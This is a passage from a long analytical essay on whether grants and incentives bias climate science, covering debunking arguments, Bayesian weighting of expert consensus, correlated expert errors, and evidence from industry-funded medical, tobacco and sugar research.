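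Oreskes also warns against insisting on one type of evidence. In an interview with Radsken, *Defending Science in a Post-fact Era*, she pointed out that nobody can run a double-blind trial of dental flossing, but dentists can see that people who floss have healthier gums. Climate scientists can't run a controlled trial either, because they have only one Earth, so they combine laboratory measurements of carbon dioxide with thermometer readings from land and sea and satellite data. Such evidence can help distinguish between possible causes of warming. A brighter sun should warm both the surface and the upper stratosphere, whereas extra carbon dioxide should warm the surface but cool the upper stratosphere, which has cooled.

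Several kinds of evidence are much stronger than one if their errors are independent. If three kinds each had a 20% chance of being wrong in a given direction, the chance of all three being wrong in that direction would be only 0.8% (0.2 × 0.2 × 0.2). If a single motive distorted all three, that chance could be close to 20%. Anyone who attributes the consensus to self-interest or funding therefore has to explain how the same motive distorted results from spectroscopy laboratories, weather stations and satellite teams.

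Scientists have agreed on false claims before, and Oreskes discusses several cases, including American geologists' rejection of continental drift. According to Kuykendall, she answers that there were warning signs at the time, usually including informed experts who disagreed, so there was no real consensus. This answer depends on how many dissenters it takes to rule out a consensus. If one well-informed dissenter is enough, Lindzen's dissent means there is no consensus on climate change, but if it takes many, some of the historical mistakes may have been consensuses after all. Surveys such as the one by Myers and colleagues measure how much scientists disagree about climate change, but nobody has a comparable figure for geologists in 1930.

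### Would scientists who wanted money sound so sure?

The RealClimate scientists who answered Lindzen thought uncertainty would bring in more money than alarm. Another Grist article likewise argues that scientists could probably win support from politicians of every party if they told governments that the warming might or might not be human-caused and that they needed more satellites to find out. Even if the cause turned out to be natural, governments would still want to know what it was and how to adapt.

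Kirk-Davidoff (2006), an atmospheric scientist who once wrote a paper with Lindzen, argued in the RealClimate post *Lindzen* that people who study the climate out of curiosity have the most to gain from doubt, because it lets them present work on, say, ice crystals in high clouds as relevant to global warming. But he conceded that 25 years earlier, when the public wasn't worried, one might have expected climate researchers to hype the problem. This is a problem for the budget argument, because scientists came to agree about the cause of global warming during those 25 years.

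Critics replied under the post that scientists can use alarm and uncertainty together to argue for funding. One quoted a paper by James Hansen, the NASA scientist who warned the US Senate about global warming in 1988. Hansen described an unusually large imbalance in the Earth's energy and, in the same passage, asked for more ocean measurements and new satellite missions. Gavin Schmidt, a climate scientist who helps run the blog, told another commenter that most climate scientists were in fact saying the remaining uncertainty was no reason to delay action.

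The critics have the stronger argument in this exchange, but only for the weak version of the incentive critique. Alarm and uncertainty are compatible because they concern different claims. A scientist can be sure that humans are warming the planet and unsure how fast the ice sheets will melt. Scientists who wanted as much money as possible for their field would probably say both, but they would also say both if both were true.

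The budget argument works better against the strong version of the self-interest explanation, which has to explain why nearly all scientists agree on the cause. In 1990 the IPCC said that the warming so far could be largely natural. That position was good for raising money, because the threat was serious and the main question was still open. Scientists who cared only about budgets would have had little reason to abandon it. An individual scientist also gains little by skewing a result to help the whole field, because thousands of other people would share any extra money.

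### The moderate position

Many people who accept the core consensus hold something like the weak version of the incentive critique. They think money and politics influence how alarmed scientists sound, which topics they study, and what they conclude at the edges of the field, where the evidence is thin.

In *The Perverse Incentives of Climate Integration*, the philosopher Eric Winsberg (2026) argues that funders push researchers in health, farming and fisheries to use climate forecasts that nobody can reliably make. One of his examples is a Canadian team that studied whether air filters are a cost-effective way to prevent childhood asthma. The team had a grant from a programme on climate change and health, and needed to estimate future wildfire smoke in each of Canada's 296 census divisions. No good forecast existed on that scale, so the team adapted a US study and assumed that smoke would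 rise by 5.5% over 13 years, with a range of 0 to 11%.

Winsberg praises the team for being open about its assumptions. But he thinks natural variability far outweighs the effect of climate change over so short a period, and that the forecast makes more smoke look inevitable even though forest managers could reduce it with controlled burns. He has no such complaint about climate models used for their original purpose, and credits them with "extraordinary progress" on large-scale, long-term trends.

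Winsberg shows how a funder could distort applied research, but not how often this happens. Several of the funding calls he lists encourage climate work without requiring it, and a 5.5% increase, with a range that starts at zero, is hardly alarmist.

Roger Pielke Jr., a political scientist, gives a larger example. Researchers who estimate future damage need a scenario for future emissions, and many chose RCP8.5, named for its radiative forcing of 8.5 watts per square metre in 2100, more than twice the forcing from doubling carbon dioxide. According to Asterisk's *Merchants of Certainty*, the scenario assumes a sixfold increase in coal use per person by 2100, yet researchers have treated it as "business as usual" and publish thousands of papers a year based on it. Pielke and Ritchie (2021), in *How Climate Scenarios Lost Touch With Reality*, called this a failure of self-correction. In *How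 Climate Science Lost Its Way on Scenarios* (2026), Pielke compared using the scenario to planning a picnic with an excellent weather forecast for Mars, because the equations are right but describe the wrong planet.

Other researchers called Pielke and Ritchie "wildly off base" in a reply in *Climate Scenarios and Reality* (Issues in Science and Technology). According to a 2026 blog post, The New Neo's *Why, we were just telling scary stories*, the modeller Detlef van Vuuren and more than 40 co-authors dropped RCP8.5 that year from the scenarios for the next IPCC assessment because it had become "implausible". The post also describes a dispute over what went wrong. The climate scientist Zeke Hausfather and the energy modeller Glen Peters think the scenario was plausible in 2011 and that cheaper clean energy and climate policy have since ruled it out. If they are right, there was much less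 of an error to correct.

Even if Pielke is right about the error, it doesn't follow that money caused it. In AEI's *Science Evolved, the Narrative Didn't*, he finds it hard to explain why researchers took so long to correct it. Convenience may be part of the reason, because modellers need standard scenarios to compare their results. A scenario for emissions in 2100 also has no bearing on what caused the warming so far.

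Asterisk calls human-caused climate change "very real" and objects mainly to the tone of headlines, such as one saying that climate change had made an Indian heat wave 30 times more likely. The analysis behind that headline also found that the heat wave was about one degree hotter than it would have been without climate change. Both numbers can be right, since a small rise in temperature can make a rare extreme much more common, but the first sounds far more frightening. Asterisk blames the tone more on campaigners and lawyers who wanted evidence of present harm than on scientists who wanted grants.

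Daniel Sarewitz, who studies science policy, is harder to classify. His *Saving Science* (2016) lists climate change among the subjects where research has often produced confusion instead of solutions. But in *How science makes environmental controversies worse* (2004), he argued that such disputes persist because science does its job "all too well". Nature is complicated, and scientists in different disciplines find different true facts about it, so each political side can pick the ones that suit it. He compared this to the 2000 US presidential election in Florida, where an unofficial newspaper recount showed that either candidate could have won, depending on the rules for judging ballots. If Sarewitz is right, some of the slant that moderates attribute to incentives would exist without them.

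### Questions that evidence can answer

Supporters of the strong incentive critique, defenders of scientific institutions and moderates expect different answers to these questions:

- Does funding change what researchers find, or mostly what they study? The strong critique needs it to change findings, including those where measurement leaves little room for judgement. Moderates expect it to affect topics a lot and findings mainly where the evidence is thin.
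- Do governments reward agreement? If they do, scientists' conclusions about the cause of warming should differ between countries with different interests, or change when a government hostile to climate policy takes over the budget.
- Do journals prefer alarming results, and if so, about what? A preference for large estimates of damage would support the moderates. The strong critique needs a bias big enough to create the evidence that humans are the main cause.
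- What did scientists conclude when their employer stood to lose from the core consensus? If incentives decide the answer, those who worked for oil companies should have reached a different one.
- What happens when sceptics recheck the data, and how have old forecasts turned out? Defenders of scientific institutions expect the sceptics to get much the same results as everyone else. They also expect the forecasts to have been roughly right, because a grant in 1980 could influence what a scientist predicted but not how warm the following decades would be.

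## When a motive counts against a belief

Evidence about grants and careers bears on the core consensus only if a person's motive for believing something can be a reason to doubt it. Many logic teachers would say it can't, and they warn students against the genetic fallacy, the mistake of judging a claim by its origin. Klement (2002), in *When Is Genetic Reasoning Not Fallacious?*, imagines a politician who supports gun control only because voters would reject her otherwise. Her motive doesn't show that the policy is bad, just as her courage wouldn't show that it was good if supporting it had cost her donations.

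The usual example from science is the chemist August Kekulé, who dreamed of a snake eating its own tail and got the idea that the benzene molecule is a ring. He later confirmed the idea with experiments, and after that its origin in a dream was no reason to doubt it. *Why the Genetic Fallacy Is Not a Fallacy* (Blog of the APA, 2021) uses the example of smoking bans. Nazi Germany had them, but the evidence that smoking is harmful is overwhelming and doesn't depend on what the Nazis thought.

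In the 1940s the writer C. S. Lewis coined the word "Bulverism" for explaining why someone is wrong before showing that he is. He named it after an imaginary boy, Ezekiel Bulver, whose story appears in Worldview Bulletin. When Bulver was five, he heard his father argue that two sides of a triangle are together longer than the third, and his mother reply, "Oh you say that because you are a man." Bulver realised that he would never have to refute anybody, because he could assume that his opponents were wrong and go straight to explaining their mistake.

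Lewis compared this to a dispute about someone's bank balance, in a passage that Futility Closet (2023) reprints in part. The account holder may well want to be rich, but the only way to find out whether his sums are wrong is to check them. If they are wrong, it then makes sense to ask whether wishful thinking caused the mistake.

A lot of popular argument about climate change fits Lewis's description. Someone who only calls climate science an industry has suggested why scientists might be wrong without showing that they are. Someone who answers a sceptical paper by naming the oil company that paid for it makes the same mistake. Lindzen doesn't really deserve this criticism, because he also published evidence for a low climate sensitivity.

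But Lewis's advice is hard to follow for people who can't do the sums. Most people who accept the core consensus have never analysed a temperature record, and they believe it because climate scientists say it's true. The scientists' reliability is a large part of their evidence, so they should care about motives that might bias the scientists, just as someone who leaves their accounts to an adviser should care whether the adviser earns a commission.

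### What a bad source can show

Klement describes a form of argument that infers a belief's truth from the best explanation of why people hold it. In the climate case, the argument is that nearly all climate scientists think humans are the main cause of the warming, that the best explanation is that the evidence persuaded them, and that the belief is therefore probably true. Because this argument depends on where the belief came from, the natural way to resist it is to explain the belief differently, though Klement notes that such a reply can look very like a textbook case of the genetic fallacy. The incentive critique is a reply of this kind, so it is a legitimate answer to "you should believe it because the experts agree", but it does not answer a measurement of how much infrared carbon dioxide absorbs.

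How much the reply achieves depends on what is wrong with the source. McBrayer (2018), in *The Epistemology of Genealogies*, imagines a driver who thinks the tank is full because the fuel gauge reads "full". If a friend finds a cut wire between the tank and the gauge, the driver loses the reason to think the tank is full but gains no reason to think it is empty. If the friend instead finds that the factory fitted the float wrongly, so the gauge reads "full" when the tank is empty, the driver should expect to run out of fuel.

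Sources that are reliably wrong are rare. Klement points out that even a magic eight-ball, a toy that gives random answers to yes-or-no questions, is right about half the time. For the incentive critique to show that humans are not the main cause of the warming, grants would have to make scientists more likely to blame humans when humans aren't the main cause than when they are. Lindzen's account of fear and funding doesn't imply that. Even if all of it is true, it implies only that scientists would blame humans whether or not humans were the main cause.

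McBrayer adds that learning what caused a belief takes away the evidence for it only if the cause and the evidence are the same thing. A physicist may have gone into climate research because jobs were available there. If satellite measurements convince her now, the job market, like Kekulé's dream, helped lead her to the belief but isn't her evidence for it. She might still worry that her salary affects how she reads the measurements, and philosophers disagree about how seriously to take such worries.

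### Debunking arguments

A debunking argument is an attempt to show that a belief is unsupported because what caused it has no connection with its truth. The philosopher Richard Joyce, whom McBrayer quotes, asks readers to imagine learning that someone once slipped them a pill that makes people believe Napoleon lost at Waterloo. Napoleon did lose, but a person who believed it only because of the pill would have no good reason to. According to the strong version of the incentive critique, grants work like the pill, and scientists would have come to agree whether or not humans were warming the planet.

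Philosophers have struggled to say exactly when an argument like this succeeds. Egeland (2022), in *The Epistemology of Debunking Argumentation*, reviews several proposals and finds counterexamples to all of them. Joyce proposed that a belief loses its support once we can explain it completely without assuming that it is true. But a commuter's present plans completely explain her belief that she will go to work tomorrow, and that belief is reasonable. Similarly, a sociologist could explain a climate scientist's opinion by listing the lectures she attended and the papers she read, without mentioning the climate, but this would not settle whether the papers were any good.

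Another proposal is to ask whether people would still hold the belief if it were false, which is close to what incentive critics usually have in mind. Egeland answers with Roger White's example of a jury that has fingerprints, eyewitnesses and DNA evidence against a defendant. If conspirators had planted all of it, the jurors would convict an innocent man and feel just as sure, but that possibility doesn't make ordinary convictions unreasonable. Similarly, the critic has to show that scientists would *probably* have agreed even if humans weren't the cause of climate change, not just that they could have.

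A belief can also remain justified after someone discovers that they might easily have believed something else. Egeland describes a girl who asks her mother where babies come from. The mother had planned to tell her about storks but, to her own surprise, tells the truth. The girl could easily have believed something false, but she learned the truth from someone who knew it. A climate scientist who would have become a sceptic under another supervisor may be in the same position.

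Egeland gives up on finding a single test. He suggests asking what reason a person's belief rests on, and then whether that is a bad reason, a good reason that other evidence defeats, or a reason the person doesn't properly rely on. In all three cases, he thinks a sound debunking argument doesn't show that the belief is false.

Vavova (2016), in *Irrelevant Influences*, focuses on how likely a mistake is. She begins with the philosopher G. A. Cohen, who noticed that philosophers of his generation who studied at Oxford tended to accept a certain distinction between kinds of truth, while those who studied at Harvard tended to reject it. Both groups knew the same arguments, and Cohen had chosen Oxford more or less on a whim. Nearly every belief has some influence like this behind it, so if all such influences were disqualifying, hardly anyone could reasonably believe anything.

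Some of them are worrying, though. Vavova imagines volunteers who read data about whether pets help chronically ill patients and come away convinced. The experimenters then reveal that half of the volunteers had first watched a video with subliminal cues that led them to misread the data. A volunteer can't reassure herself by remembering how convincing the data looked, since they would also have looked convincing if she had seen the cues. She now has a 50% chance of having misjudged the data, which is quite different from the mere possibility of error that everyone faces.

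The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin disagreed. He thought that people either have good reasons for a belief or don't, and that someone whose upbringing led them to the right answer can consider themselves lucky. Vavova replies that this rule would let a person ignore the discovery that a hypnotist had made them believe the capital of Maine was Portland rather than Augusta. She argues that people should revise a belief to the extent that they have good reason, independent of the disputed belief and the arguments for it, to think they are mistaken.

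Her rule restricts both sides of the climate debate. A climate scientist can't dismiss the worry about grants by citing strong evidence for human-caused warming, because a bias could have affected how she views that evidence, and a critic can't prove the bias by saying that scientists believe something false, because that is the question in dispute. To give people a reason to lower their confidence in a result, someone has to show that grants are likely to have distorted it, not just that they could have. Between the possible and the likely distortions are what Yarandi (2023), in *On the Practical Significance of Irrelevant Factors*, calls "gray cases", where a suspicious origin is a reason to investigate but not yet a reason to give up the belief.

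### How much a consensus is worth

Bayes' theorem makes it possible to calculate what a successful critique would change. For someone who learns that scientists agree on a claim,

new odds = old odds × (chance of agreement if the claim is true) / (chance of agreement if it is false)

Suppose a reader starts out 50% confident that humans are the main cause of the warming, and that scientists would reach a consensus with probability 0.9 if the claim were true and 0.1 if it were false. Learning of the consensus multiplies the odds by nine, which raises the reader's confidence to 90%. If a critic then shows that incentives are strong enough to produce agreement with probability 0.6 even when the claim is false, the consensus multiplies the odds by only 1.5, and the reader's confidence should be 60%. If that probability is 0.9 instead, the consensus is equally likely whether or not the claim is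 true, and the reader should stay at 50%.

| Chance of agreement if the claim is false | Reader who starts at 20% | Reader who starts at 50% | Reader who starts at 95% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 69% | 90% | 99.4% |
| 0.6 | 27% | 60% | 96.6% |
| 0.9 | 20% | 50% | 95% |

A completely successful critique removes only the support that the scientists' agreement gave the claim. Readers would become less confident than they were before learning of the agreement only if scientists were more likely to agree on the claim when it was false, as with McBrayer's wrongly fitted float. Someone who was already 95% confident because of the physics and the temperature records would stay at 95%.

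Anyone who accepts the strong version of the incentive critique still has to look at the evidence about the climate itself. *The Genetic Fallacy*, an essay from the LessWrong forum, similarly advises people who lose faith in a source to doubt whatever they learned from it without rejecting it all outright, and to give technical arguments priority over speculation about motives.

Suppose a reader is unsure whether the critique is right, and thinks there is a 30% chance that incentives are strong enough to make the figure 0.9 and a 70% chance that it is 0.1. The overall chance of agreement if the claim is false is then 0.3 × 0.9 + 0.7 × 0.1 = 0.34. The consensus is still evidence for the claim, but it raises this reader's confidence from 50% to 73%, well short of 90%.

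Pressure to agree can also make agreement weaker evidence without weakening dissent. Suppose a scientist under no pressure would say humans are the main cause of warming with probability 0.9 if that were true and 0.1 if it weren't, and that worry about grants makes half of the would-be dissenters say the same. A scientist's agreement then raises the odds that humans are the main cause by a factor of 0.95 / 0.55, or about 1.7, instead of nine. Dissent still lowers the odds by a factor of nine (0.45 / 0.05), as it would without the pressure. If dissenters like Lindzen really do face such pressure, this is a good reason to listen to them, and an equally good reason to listen to an oil company's scientist who reports that burning oil warms the planet.

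### When a thousand experts count as ten

The experts' errors must be independent for each statement of agreement to multiply the odds by the same factor. If they were independent and that factor were 1.7, the 151 experts who agreed in the survey by Myers and colleagues would settle the question beyond reasonable doubt, even after allowing for the two who didn't.

Clemen and Winkler (1985), in *Limits for the Precision and Value of Information from Dependent Sources*, showed that a set of dependent sources carries as much information as a smaller number of independent ones, and that the difference can be remarkably large. The simplest case is easy to work out. Suppose *n* experts each estimate some quantity, such as climate sensitivity. Each estimate has an error of typical size *σ*, and the errors of any two experts have a correlation of *r*. The average of all the estimates then has a variance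 (its typical squared error) of

*σ*² × (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*) / *n*

The average of *m* independent estimates would have a variance of *σ*² / *m*. The two are equal when

*m* = *n* / (1 + (*n* − 1)*r*)

so this is the number of independent experts that the group is worth:

| Correlation between errors | 10 experts | 153 experts | 1,000 experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10 | 153 | 1,000 |
| 0.01 | 9.2 | 61 | 91 |
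| 0.1 | 5.3 | 9.4 | 9.9 |
| 0.5 | 1.8 | 2.0 | 2.0 |

If the correlation between experts' errors is 0.1, a thousand experts provide about as much information as ten independent ones, and going from 153 experts to 1,000 adds less than half an independent expert's worth. Adding ten outsiders whose errors were unrelated to anyone else's would roughly double the information.

Ten independent experts could still provide strong evidence. If each were right 70% of the time and all ten agreed, even odds would become about 4,800 to 1. But the formula applies to averages, and on a yes-or-no question it also matters how the correlation arises. Suppose that 1,000 such experts normally think for themselves, but there is a 10% chance that they all copy one colleague. The correlation is again 0.1. If they are unanimous, they almost certainly copied, because 1,000 people who are each right 70% of the time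 would almost never all agree if they thought for themselves. Their verdict is then no stronger as evidence than the colleague's opinion alone, which gives odds of 7 to 3.

Climate experts are probably right far more than 70% of the time about a question as basic as what is causing the warming, so near-unanimity among them is less suspicious. But a critic who could identify one influence strong enough to sway nearly all of them would have a serious argument, however many scientists agreed.

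Experts' errors are correlated when the same thing can mislead many of them. *Combining Overlapping Information* examined the case where experts draw on some of the same information. Climate scientists share temperature records, satellite data and parts of their computer models. They read the same journals, and those who trained together may have picked up the same habits, like Cohen's generation at Oxford. Many also depend on government money, the influence that incentive critics stress. That isn't obviously the biggest influence, because an undetected fault in a widely used dataset could mislead even people who had no interest in the result.

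Correlated errors are easy to confuse with correlated opinions. Astronomers all think the Moon orbits the Earth, and this isn't a sign that they copied each other. Experts who are right will agree however independent they are, so nobody can work out *r* from near-unanimous agreement alone.

Experts' errors are less correlated when the experts differ in whatever might have misled them. A team that measures temperature from satellites avoids the faults of weather stations, though the same government may fund both. To test the influence of money, we need scientists with different funders or with an interest in the opposite answer. The economic geologists surveyed by Myers and colleagues are a partial example, because most of them agreed with the consensus even though their field includes fossil fuels. Physics that predates large research budgets is also useful, because grants can't have influenced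 it.

### One standard for both sides

Critics of climate science complain that only dissenters have their motives questioned. The Mises Institute, a libertarian organisation in Alabama, published a post objecting to a *New York Times* article that attributed doubts about climate change to ideology and fossil fuel money. The article didn't consider whether ideology, or the billions of dollars that pay for climate research, might also affect the mainstream view.

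Defenders of the consensus complain in turn that critics scrutinise grants but overlook the money on their own side. The Conversation's *What do sugar and climate change have in common?* argues that there are "buckets of money" for contrarians, so scientists who cared only about getting rich wouldn't bother with grants. It adds that a company has a financial stake in what a study finds, whereas the reviewers of a grant proposal have at most "a commitment to validating knowledge". The article concedes that this commitment can bias reviewers, but argues that the effect is likely to be weaker than that of a financial stake.

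The Mises post is right that if motives are relevant on one side, they are relevant on both. The motives needn't be equally strong, though, and The Conversation may be right that company money distorts research more. Establishing that would take evidence of how much each kind of funding changes findings, not just a description of the funders.

Lewis noticed the same double standard. According to a comment on A Pilgrim in Narnia's *The Words C.S. Lewis Made Up* (2017), he wrote that Bulverism tries to show that other people's beliefs have causes while ours have reasons. Neither political side seems immune. *At Least Bias is Bipartisan* (Ditto and colleagues, 2018) pooled the results of many experiments and found about as much partisan bias in liberals as in conservatives.

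In *Debunking Biased Thinkers (Including Ourselves)*, Ballantyne (2015) reviews research on the "bias blind spot", people's tendency to see bias in others more than in themselves. People judge others by their behaviour but rely on introspection to judge themselves, and introspection doesn't reveal most biases. Ballantyne compares them to a pilot flying a small plane at high altitude, who knows that a shortage of oxygen may be impairing her judgement and that she would feel clear-headed even if it were. Checking her fuel calculation again won't help, so she needs an oxygen detector.

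Ballantyne then asks when someone is entitled to call an opponent biased. One approach is to show that some factor tends to bias judgements of this kind, that it applies to the opponent, and that a proper search has found nothing to counteract it. For example, a father's opinion that his son played best at a school music contest counts for little, but it counts for more if he is a professional judge trained to avoid favouritism. This approach is better than calling opponents biased just because we are sure they are wrong, which would let people dismiss all disagreement.

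Ballantyne treats climate researchers with oil money as an easy case of bias. A critic could say the same of researchers with government money, so both cases deserve the full test. For scientists on government grants, the critic has to show that grants bias findings about the cause of the warming, not just findings about future crop losses. The critic also has to consider what might counteract the bias, such as the credit for overturning an accepted result. A defender of the consensus who suspects a sceptic with industry money has to show that such money biases the kind of work the sceptic did, then check whether the sceptic was free to publish any result and whether others could repeat the analysis.

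Accusations of bias are easy to make. Slate Star Codex's *Caution On Bias Arguments* (2019) points out that one can think of a bias for any side of any issue, and accepts such arguments mainly when the bias is news to the listener, when someone has measured it, or when a less biased source is available. Most people already know that scientists depend on grants, so critics would do better to measure the effect of this funding, or to name a group whose judgement they would trust more and find out what that group concluded.

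Even a proven bias only makes someone's word less reliable, and doesn't affect a calculation that other people can repeat. When Legates and colleagues argued that the consensus was 0.3%, they deserved an answer about how to count abstracts, whoever had paid them. The temperature records that NASA and NOAA compile likewise deserve to be judged on their methods, even by people who distrust the US government.

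## How money and status can change research findings

The best measurements of how funding changes findings come from medicine. Companies and independent researchers often test similar treatments, and most published trials name their funders, so it is fairly easy to compare company-funded trials with independent ones. Researchers have made these comparisons for more than 25 years, and they usually find that funding affects the results.

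The standard summary is *Industry sponsorship and research outcome*, a 2017 review by Cochrane, an organisation that pools medical evidence. It combines 75 papers that compared industry-sponsored studies of drugs or devices with other studies. The papers cover more than 8,000 trials, according to *Epistemic Corruption, the Pharmaceutical Industry, and the Body of Medical Science*. Sponsored studies were 1.27 times as likely to find that the sponsor's product worked (margin of error 1.17 to 1.37) and 1.34 times as likely to reach a favourable overall conclusion. So if 60% of the other studies found that a product worked, about 76% of sponsored ones would.

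The reviewers also found that the sponsored studies were not badly done by the usual criteria. They were better at blinding, which means keeping people from knowing who received which treatment, but their conclusions matched their results less often. A referee who checked only the methods would therefore miss whatever makes sponsored studies more favourable.

Some of the difference may come from companies choosing to test drugs that already look promising, rather than from bias. The review also doesn't define sponsorship precisely, a flaw criticized on the blog Absolutely Maybe, so its results don't distinguish trials for which a company only donated some pills from trials the company ran itself.

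In *Funding of Clinical Trials and Reported Drug Efficacy*, Oostrom (2024) dealt with the first problem by comparing trials of the same drugs. For example, Wyeth alone funded 14 trials of its antidepressant Effexor against a rival, Prozac. Effexor did better in 12 of them, but in only one of three trials with other funding. Across antidepressants and antipsychotics, a drug appeared 49% more effective when its manufacturer sponsored the trial than when someone else tested it against the same competitors.

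Most of that gap came from publication bias. Sponsored trials were more likely to be published if the sponsor's drug had done well, and the gap shrank a lot when Oostrom added unpublished trials. She found no sign that sponsors had chosen doses, trial lengths or patients to favor their own drugs.

### Tobacco and sugar

Research on passive smoking shows a far larger difference. Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero (1998) found 106 review articles on its health effects, published between 1980 and 1995. Of the reviews by authors with tobacco industry ties, 94% concluded that passive smoking is harmless, compared with 13% of the others. The quality of the articles didn't explain the difference. BMJ's *Links to Tobacco Industry Influences Review Conclusions* reports that authors with industry ties were "88 times more likely" to reach this conclusion, but that number is an odds ratio, and they were actually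 about seven times as likely. Three quarters of the reviews didn't disclose who had funded them, so most readers couldn't have taken the funding into account.

The count doesn't show whether the money changed anyone's mind. Tobacco companies could have got the same result by funding scientists who already doubted that passive smoking was harmful. Historians disagree on a similar question about sugar.

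In 1965 the Sugar Research Foundation, an industry group, commissioned Harvard nutrition scientists to review the evidence on diet and heart disease. Kearns, Schmidt and Glantz (2016), in *Sugar Industry and Coronary Heart Disease Research*, reconstructed the events from the group's internal documents. The foundation set the review's objective, supplied articles and received drafts. It paid the equivalent of $50,000 in 2016 money, according to *Sugar Papers Reveal Industry Role in Shifting National Heart Disease Focus* (2016), a summary from UCSF, where the three researchers worked. The review, published in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1967, attributed heart disease to fat and cholesterol, played down the evidence against sugar and did not mention the foundation.

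Two historians, David Merritt Johns and Gerald Oppenheimer, replied that there had been no "sugar conspiracy" (CUNY SPH, *Researchers challenge claims that sugar industry shifted blame to fat*, 2018). The Harvard team had just finished a study in which saturated fat raised cholesterol and sugar had little effect. The dairy industry had paid for it and was dismayed by the result. The sugar industry later heard about the findings and paid the same scientists to elaborate on what they already thought.

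Kearns, Schmidt and colleagues answered in *The sugar industry's influence on policy* (2018) that the team's earlier findings were irrelevant, because the review had judged studies of sugar by a harsher standard than studies of fat. Johns and Oppenheimer responded in the same pages that reviews of that era normally mixed evidence with the authors' opinions, and that nobody had shown this one would have been different without the money. But the order of events is less clear than they suggest, because one of the review's authors, Fredrick Stare, had been receiving sugar industry money since 1944, at first for work on tooth decay, according to *The sugar industry's efforts to manipulate research on fluoride effectiveness and toxicity* (2025).

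The documents show that the industry steered the review and that readers weren't told, but not that it bought the scientists' opinion. The Conversation goes too far in saying that sugar money helped produce the consensus about fat, since the American Heart Association had already advised people to eat less saturated fat. The industry seems to have found scientists whose sincere views suited it and helped them promote those views.

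### How far training protects judgement

When money changes a scientist's opinion, it probably does so through motivated reasoning more often than through fraud. Professional training might give some protection, and researchers have tested this on judges. Yale law professor Dan Kahan's research group, the Cultural Cognition Project, had found that ordinary people acting as jurors could see protesters as intimidating because they disliked the protesters' message. Kahan wanted to know whether judges would do the same.

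Kahan, Hoffman and colleagues (2016), in *"Ideology" or "Situation Sense"?*, gave 253 sitting judges and 800 members of the public invented cases about what a law meant. Each case came in versions that differed in a politically charged detail. In one case, an officer had alerted a family-counselling centre that was either pro-choice or pro-life. Among members of the public with egalitarian and individualist values, 52% said the officer had broken the law when the centre was pro-choice, and 60% said so when it was pro-life.

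The judges were just as divided as the public about climate change and marijuana, but their values had no visible effect on how they read the laws. Lawyers did equally well, while law students were only slightly less biased than the public. Training and experience seemed to protect people's judgement only within their profession.

Later work on judges is less reassuring. For *Judges in the Lab* (2021), Holger Spamann and colleagues gave 299 judges from seven countries up to 55 minutes to decide a criminal appeal. A relevant precedent barely affected their decisions, and apparently had less effect than details that should not have counted, such as whether the defendant was sympathetic.

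None of these judges stood to gain financially from their answers, but medical researchers often do. Pacific Standard's *The Other Money Problem in Drug Trials* reports that more than half of the lead investigators in one sample of drug trials had financial ties to the industry. Those ties were associated with positive results even after accounting for who funded the trial. The ties may have biased investigators despite their medical training, though companies may also have preferred to hire investigators who already liked their drugs.

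Strong evidence limits the effect of bias. The Conversation argues that biases decide the outcome only when the evidence is fairly evenly balanced. Suppose wishful thinking makes a scientist put the odds that a claim is true at a third of what the evidence supports. If the evidence favours the claim by 2 to 1, the scientist will put the odds at 2 to 3 and wrongly reject it. If the evidence favours it by 1,000 to 1, the scientist will put the odds at about 333 to 1 and still accept it.

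### White hat bias

People can also distort evidence when no money is at stake. In 2010, the obesity researchers Mark Cope and David Allison coined the term "white hat bias" for distorting information in the service of a cause that seems righteous. They looked at how later papers described two trials of ways to reduce children's consumption of fizzy drinks. The trials had mixed results, but most of the papers made them sound more favourable. Cope and Allison had both received money from food and drink companies, but readers can check their count against the papers themselves.

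Johns and Oppenheimer make a similar complaint about the sugar story. They think conspiratorial accounts can distort history "in the service of contemporary causes". One of the researchers behind the 2016 paper leads a university initiative on the health risks of sugar, but that alone doesn't show that she misread the documents.

White hat bias may be harder to spot than a financial conflict, because journals ask authors to declare payments but not whether they hope their results will make people healthier. The bias also doesn't go away when the funding changes.

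### Honest scientists and a misled audience

An audience can end up with a false belief even if nobody who does the research is biased. Philosophers of science study how this happens with a simulation that economists designed and Kevin Zollman adapted to science. It works roughly as follows:

1. Scientists choose between treatment A, which everyone knows works half the time, and treatment B, which is either a bit better or a bit worse. In fact B is better, but they don't know that.
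2. Each scientist starts with a random degree of confidence in B and gives patients whichever treatment they think is better.
3. They share their results with the colleagues they are connected to, and everyone updates their confidence using Bayes' theorem.
4. This repeats until everyone is almost certain that B is better, or until everyone has settled on A.

The community sometimes reaches the wrong conclusion through bad luck. If B does badly in a few early tests, everyone may give up on it, and then nobody produces the evidence that would correct the mistake.

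*How to Beat Science and Influence People* (Weatherall, O'Connor and Bruner, 2018) added policymakers, who learn from scientists but do no research, and a propagandist, who wants the policymakers to prefer A. In one version, called selective sharing, the propagandist looks through the scientists' results each round and passes on only those that favour A.

A small example shows why it works. Suppose that B works either 60% or 40% of the time, and the truth is 60%. Ten scientists each try it on ten patients and have 3, 4, 5, 5, 6, 6, 7, 7, 8 and 9 successes, which is a typical spread. Each success multiplies the odds that B is the better treatment by 1.5 (0.6 / 0.4), and each failure divides them by 1.5, so the evidence multiplies the odds by

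1.5^(successes − failures)

The propagandist shares only the two worst results. A policymaker who started at 50% would then reach very different conclusions depending on what else they heard:

| What the policymaker hears | Successes | Confidence that B is better |
|---|---|---|
| All ten studies | 60 of 100 | 99.97% |
| Only the propagandist's two | 7 of 20 | 8% |
| The propagandist's two and one scientist with 6 successes | 13 of 30 | 16% |
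| All ten, with the propagandist's two counted twice | 67 of 120 | 99.7% |

All ten scientists did careful work and published it, the propagandist reported nothing false, and the policymaker's arithmetic was correct. But the policymaker mistakenly treated two hand-picked studies as a fair sample.

The simulations gave similar results. In many of them, all the scientists came to believe the truth while the policymakers became nearly certain of the opposite. Policymakers who listened to more scientists were harder to fool. However, the model assumes that policymakers never wonder why the propagandist chose those studies, whereas someone who knew there were ten studies would ask about the other eight.

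Tobacco companies used this method in 1954, when their research committee sent nearly 200,000 doctors, journalists and policymakers a pamphlet that emphasised favourable studies and questioned the rest. Journalists can have a similar effect without meaning to. If a reporter, trying to be fair, describes one study with seven successes and one with three, the two cancel out and readers remain 50% confident, even though the ten studies together leave almost no doubt.

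Weatherall and colleagues also modelled a company that runs its own studies and publishes only the ones it likes. This was often less effective than selective sharing, which uses other people's research. In the example above, about one study in six would have fewer than five successes, so a company would need to run about 12 studies to get two it could use.

### Choosing which scientists to fund

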